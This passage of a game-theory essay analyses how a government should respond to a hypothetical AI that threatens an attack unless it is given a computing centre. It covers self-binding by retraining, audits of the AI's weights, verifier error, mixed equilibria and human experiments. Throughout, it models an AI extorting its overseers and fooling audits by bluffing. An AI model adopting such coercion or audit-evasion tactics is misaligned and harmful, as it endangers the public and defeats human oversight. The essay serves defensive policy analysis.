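Suppose the audit of the weights leaves a 77% chance that the AI really has a disposition to retaliate, as in the earlier example where bluffers rarely fooled the audit. If it does, the verifier sees a 70% chance that the inspected copy controls the attack. If both are true, there is an 80% chance that nothing will reverse the change before the AI has to act. Assume for now that an unbound AI never retaliates. Then

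q = 0.77 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.43

If bluffers often pass the audit, the 77% falls to 36%, and q falls to about 0.20. The table uses r = 0.15 for both audits.

| How often bluffers fool the audit | q | q − r | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from conceding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 0.43 | 0.28 | 43 | 35 | Concede |
| Often | 0.20 | 0.05 | 20 | 35 | Refuse |

The verifier has to estimate each percentage assuming that the earlier conditions hold. For example, a hidden older copy might control the attack, and it might also be able to reverse the change in the inspected copy. A verifier who lowered both percentages because the hidden copy might control the attack would count the same doubt twice and put q too low.

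The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others fixed, before the government should refuse after the better audit.

| Input | Estimate | Refusing becomes better | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition is present | 77% | below 62.5% | 14.5 points |
| Inspected copy controls the attack | 70% | below 57% | 13 points |
| Change is not reversed | 80% | below 65% | 15 points |
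| Harm follows a concession (r) | 15% | above 23% | 8 points |

A one-point change in r matters most, because r enters the rule directly while each of the other inputs is multiplied by two numbers below 1. But the verifier's uncertainty about the disposition covers a much wider range. Lowering the probability of the disposition from 77% to 36% lowers q by 0.23, and better evidence about the other inputs can hardly make up for that. With the weaker audit, even if the verifier were certain that the inspected copy is in control and that nothing will reverse the change, q − r would be only 0.21. So the most useful things to know are how often a bluffer could pass the audit and what the AI would do after a concession.

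### If an unbound AI might retaliate anyway

Real systems do not always calculate correctly, so an AI might carry out its threat without having bound itself. Let b be the chance that a working commitment is in place, 0.43 or 0.20 above, and u the chance that the AI retaliates without one. Then

q = b + (1 − b) × u

If u is 0.1, q rises from 0.43 to 0.49 after the better audit and from 0.20 to 0.28 after the weaker one. After the weaker audit, the government should still refuse as long as u is below about 0.19.

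This assumes that the extra retaliation happens only after refusals. An erratic AI might also attack after a concession. A separate 10% chance of that would raise r from 0.15 to 0.235 and bring q − r after the weaker audit back to about 0.05. Erratic behaviour strengthens the case for conceding only if refusal provokes it.

For a catastrophic threat, u alone can be high enough to justify conceding. If the loss from retaliation would be 1,000, the threshold is 0.02. With u at 0.05 and r at 0.01, the government should concede even if it has proved that the AI is unbound. To justify refusing, it would also need to know that the AI lacks the means to attack or is very unlikely to attack on impulse.

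### How a small error can undo a commitment

So far the AI's choice has been fixed and only the government's knowledge has varied. But an AI that knows how reliable the verifier is can consider that when deciding whether to bind itself. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of committing first disappears if the other side observes the commitment with even slight error.

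An example with r = 0 shows why. Suppose binding lowers the AI's payoff by 1, perhaps because it uses computing time or risks botched retraining. The verifier reports either "bound" or "not bound", and each report is wrong 5% of the time. With perfect observation, the AI would bind itself, the government would concede, and the AI would get 20 − 1 = 19.

If the AI is certain to bind itself and the government knows this, a report of "not bound" must be a mistake, so the government ignores it and concedes. But the AI can then skip the binding and get 20 instead of 19, because the government concedes whatever the report is. So the AI cannot be certain to bind itself in a pure-strategy equilibrium, where neither side randomises. In the only such equilibrium here, the AI never binds itself and the government always refuses.

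This argument holds however small the verifier's error rate is, even if it is one in a million. It requires binding to have some downside for the AI, since otherwise the AI would gain nothing by skipping it. It also requires that the verifier could give either report whether or not the AI is bound.

That last assumption often fails in practice. Suppose the verifier usually learns nothing, but has a 5% chance of finding conclusive proof that an unbound AI is bluffing, such as a reply that always makes it back down. If the government concedes unless it has such proof, an AI that skips the binding gets 20 in 95% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 19, which is no more than it would get by binding. Binding for certain can now be an equilibrium, because the government has no reason to dismiss the proof as an error. A small chance of conclusive proof can therefore support a commitment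 that a test with 95% accuracy cannot, at least when neither side randomises.

### The reply from mixed strategies

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. They showed that when the observation error is small, his game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation.

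The threat, too, has a mixed equilibrium, in which the AI binds itself about 83% of the time. The government always concedes after a report of "bound" and about 94% of the time after a report of "not bound".

Among 1,000 such AIs, about 826 are bound, and the verifier wrongly clears 41 of them as "not bound". It correctly clears 165 of the 174 that are unbound. So 41 of the 206 AIs that it clears, or 20%, are bound. That is exactly the threshold, so the government is willing either to concede or to refuse, even after the verifier reports "not bound".

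The AI has no reason to change its behaviour either. Let β be the chance that the government concedes after "not bound". Binding brings the AI 17.5 + 1.5β on average, and bluffing brings 1 + 19β. The two are equal when β is about 0.94. Each then brings about 18.9, almost as much as the 19 the AI would get with perfect observation. The 83% can describe either a single AI choosing at random or a population of AIs, some of which bind themselves while the rest bluff.

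Equilibria with little or no binding also exist:

| How often the AI binds itself | Government after "bound" | Government after "not bound" | AI's average | Government's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| About 1.3% | Concedes 40% of the time | Refuses | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| About 83% | Concedes | Concedes 94% of the time | 18.9 | −20 |

The government would prefer the equilibrium without binding, but theorists disagree about which one to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a method for choosing among equilibria that selects the one with frequent commitment. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment*, Oechssler and Schlag found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they studied lead to the one without it. For games with any number of players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger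 (1996) showed in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that small errors always leave at least one of the perfect-observation outcomes approximately intact, barring special coincidences in the payoffs.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think Bagwell's result is unlikely to hold in realistic settings. In his equilibrium, the second player ignores the evidence because it already knows what the first player did. Real decision-makers are rarely so sure, since they may be wrong about the other side's preferences, beliefs or rationality. If that doubt affects their decision, the evidence is useful to them, and the first player again has a reason to influence it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite Maggi's *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999), which found that the first player's private information can restore the value of commitment even without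 randomising.

Their objection seems particularly strong for AI systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict. In the example, suppose more than 1.3% of threatening AIs would bind themselves regardless of the government's likely response, through miscalculation or some quirk of training. A report of "bound" would then be right often enough for the government to concede. An AI that did calculate would on average get 17.5 by binding, but only 1 by bluffing if the government refused after a report of "not bound". A few reckless AIs could therefore make binding worthwhile for careful ones, and the equilibria with little or no binding would disappear.

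### When looking costs something

Verification takes time and money. John Morgan and Felix Várdy showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that in many standard games a small cost of observing the first player's move is enough to destroy the value of commitment. Their earlier paper, *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (2005), explains why by analysing rivals competing for a prize, such as lobbyists seeking a favourable law. If the second player can work out what the first must have done, it won't pay anything to look. The first player then knows that nobody will look, and acts as though its move were invisible.

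In those contests, the first player can't credibly randomise to give the second player a reason to look, because it can choose any level of effort and one level is always strictly best. An AI that can only bind itself or bluff has just two choices, however. Várdy showed in 2004 that games with a limited number of choices have a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment, provided that looking doesn't take too many resources.

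In the running example, suppose the government can pay 2 for a perfect inspection. In one equilibrium, the AI binds itself 90% of the time, and the government inspects 5% of the time and otherwise concedes without inspecting. An inspection saves the government 20 in the 10% of cases where the AI is bluffing, so the expected saving equals the cost of 2. The AI earns 19, as it would if the government always saw everything.

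Morgan and Várdy found another exception, where the second player observes a result that depends partly on luck. A long jumper, for example, can see how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Because luck affects the distance, the result is worth knowing even if the effort was predictable. Commitment then keeps its full value if observing the result is easy enough. The 2013 paper adds that commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, for instance if they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

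Self-modification resembles the long jump, because an AI may try to install a goal and fail. Suppose the AI always tries, which lowers its payoff by 1, and succeeds 70% of the time. A government that concedes without inspecting loses 20. Inspecting lowers the government's payoff by 2, but its average total loss falls to 16, because it can refuse in the 30% of cases where the attempt failed. It therefore inspects even though it knows that the AI tried. The AI earns 13 on average by trying and would earn nothing otherwise. For commitments made by retraining, this exception probably describes the situation better than the rule does. It is also another reason to test the finished model rather than rely on its training records, which may show only that the AI tried, as the government already assumed.

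### What people did in experiments

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with economics students in Berlin. A leader chose between a commitment move and an ordinary move, and a follower then responded. If the leader committed and the follower gave way, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. If both played the ordinary move, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. The leader could earn 6.40 by not committing if the follower gave way in the mistaken belief that the leader had committed. The leader was therefore tempted not to commit, much like the AI in the example.

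The leader wrote the move on a sticker and put it inside an envelope. A random draw from 100 numbered chips then determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the false one on the outside. In each of three groups, 20 leaders played five rounds, each with a different follower. Another 11 leaders played ten rounds with a 10% error rate.

| Chance of a false report | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
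|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When reports of the leaders' moves were wrong 10% of the time, inexperienced leaders behaved roughly as Bagwell predicted. They stopped doing so as they learned that committing benefited them, because most followers took the reports at face value. In the games with errors, followers who received a report of commitment refused to give way in only 16 of 212 cases. In the group without errors, some leaders seem to have changed their moves out of boredom.

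Results from the last rounds are compatible with van Damme and Hurkens' mixed equilibrium, which predicts that 99% of leaders commit when the error rate is 1%, and 90% when it is 10%. But Huck and Müller call the support tentative because few followers received a report of the ordinary move. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Morgan and Várdy's 2004 experiments on costly observation had similar results, with the advantage of committing surviving when the cost was low and disappearing when it was high.

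Students playing for a few marks are a weak guide to how ministers would respond to an attack, and the followers weren't under threat. But the experiments suggest that it's risky for a government to count on Bagwell's result for protection. If officials treat a verifier's report as fact, as most of the followers did, an AI can gain from binding itself even when the verifier sometimes makes mistakes.

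### Whether to inspect at all

A government could try to avoid the problem by refusing to examine the AI's evidence. Leskelä pointed out that the target of a threat, unlike a party to a contract, has little reason to help verify it. She compares the threatener to a kidnapper, who could hardly have a lawyer draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if nobody pays.

The example supports her if the AI has not yet decided whether to bind itself. As before, an AI that knows nobody will inspect it does better by bluffing than by binding itself. It therefore does not bind itself, and a government that knows this can safely refuse. Neither side loses anything, whereas the government would lose 20 in the equilibrium with frequent binding.

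The policy only works if the AI knows about it. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) describes an experiment in which two people divided 100 points. The first player made a demand, then the second did, and both got nothing if the demands totaled more than 100. In one version, the second player could commit beforehand not to see the first player's demand, and the first player learned of this decision. In another, the second player had the same choice, but the first player did not learn what they had decided.

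| Second player's decision | Average earnings if the decision was visible | Average earnings if the decision was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not to look | 46.3 | 21.4 |
| To look | 31.2 | 33.7 |

When first players could see that their partner would not look, they nearly always asked for half. When they couldn't see the partner's decision, they asked for about 60 on average whatever it was, and a partner who had chosen not to look often asked for too much. Even when decisions were visible, people took time to learn the advantage of not looking. More than 60% chose to look in the first of 15 rounds, and fewer than 15% did towards the end. Poulsen and Roos (2010) also report in *Do people make strategic commitments?* that people learned this only after a long time.

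A government that says it will not examine the AI's files would have trouble convincing the AI that it won't look. Once the AI has sent them, officials could examine them in secret, and they would have good reasons to, such as finding passwords and planning a defence. An AI that expects this would ignore the official policy. To convince it, the government might have to refuse delivery of the files or destroy them in front of witnesses, and it would then lose their defensive value.

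The policy also fails against an AI that binds itself without considering whether anyone will look. Leskelä allows that an AI could commit itself to a threat regardless of whether the target listens, although she considers this unwise. Suppose 5% of threatening AIs do it anyway. If retaliation would cause a loss of 100, a government that never looks and always refuses loses 5 on average, much less than the 20 it would lose by conceding. If retaliation would cause a loss of 1,000, the government loses 50 on average, which is more than it would lose by conceding.

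If the AI has already made its choice, the government's policy on auditing can no longer influence it, so an audit is useful only if it could change the government's decision. If the chance that the disposition is present is 30% before the audit, and the other figures are unchanged, then q is 0.168. The table shows the government's expected loss if it makes the better choice each time.

| Information | Retaliation costs 100 | Retaliation costs 1,000 |
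|---|---|---|
| No audit | 16.8 | 168 |
| Audit that bluffers rarely fool | 14.2 | 86 |
| Audit that bluffers often fool | 16.8 | 146 |

When retaliation would cause a loss of 100, the better audit is worth 2.6, and the weaker one is worth nothing because the government should refuse whatever the audit finds. When retaliation would cause a loss of 1,000, the government has little basis for choosing without an audit, since refusing has an expected loss of 168 and conceding a loss of 170. Even the weaker audit then reduces the expected loss by 22, partly by exposing bluffs and partly by identifying threats that the government would otherwise have ignored.

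So Leskelä's argument is strongest for moderate threats and for policies that governments announce before any AI makes a demand. If an AI has already made a catastrophic threat, the government should usually inspect.

Her distinction between threats and promises also applies within a single demand. When a government is seriously considering a concession, both it and the AI benefit from proof that the AI would hold back afterwards.

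### What a concession does to later threats

The one-encounter rule ignores the later threats that conceding encourages, unless the government adds the expected loss from them to the loss from conceding. After the better audit, q − r was 0.28, so conceding is the better choice only while the total loss from it stays below 28. The computing centre accounts for 20 of that, which leaves 8 for later demands. If each further demand would add a loss of 20, the government should refuse once it expects conceding to bring more than about 0.4 further demands, as it would with a 41% chance of a single repeat.

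With a loss of 1,000 and the same q and r, refusing becomes better only when the total cost exceeds 281, which allows for about 13 further demands. Concern about encouraging others can therefore easily decide how to answer a moderate threat, but it is much less likely to outweigh a credible threat of catastrophe.

Other AIs may learn from what the government does. If the act of binding itself reduces an AI's payoff by 1, the AI gains from binding only if it expects the government to concede more than about 37% of the time. Suppose the government has conceded to three of the nine AIs that it believed were bound. A new AI that expects the same rate of concession expects to lose 1 by binding itself. If the government concedes to the tenth AI, the rate rises to 40% and the next AI can expect to gain 1; if it refuses, the rate falls to 30% and the next AI can expect to lose 2.

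A secret concession would not change what other AIs expect, but the AI that received it would still know about it. A refusal deters future threats only if other AIs hear about it and respond to incentives, and the government may have to suffer an attack to set that example. Nobody has data on how strongly AIs would respond, so any estimate of how many further demands to expect would be largely guesswork. A verifier could still report how many further demands would change the decision, and leave officials to judge whether that many are likely.

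An AI that keeps its word after one concession builds a record of keeping promises, but Leskelä warns that such records are unreliable when the stakes grow over time. An AI that planned to break its word over something large would have good reason to keep it over something small, and it has fewer future dealings to protect as the stakes rise. If an AI took half the computing centre, kept the peace for a year and then demanded the other half, that year of peace would be weak evidence that r was low for the second demand.
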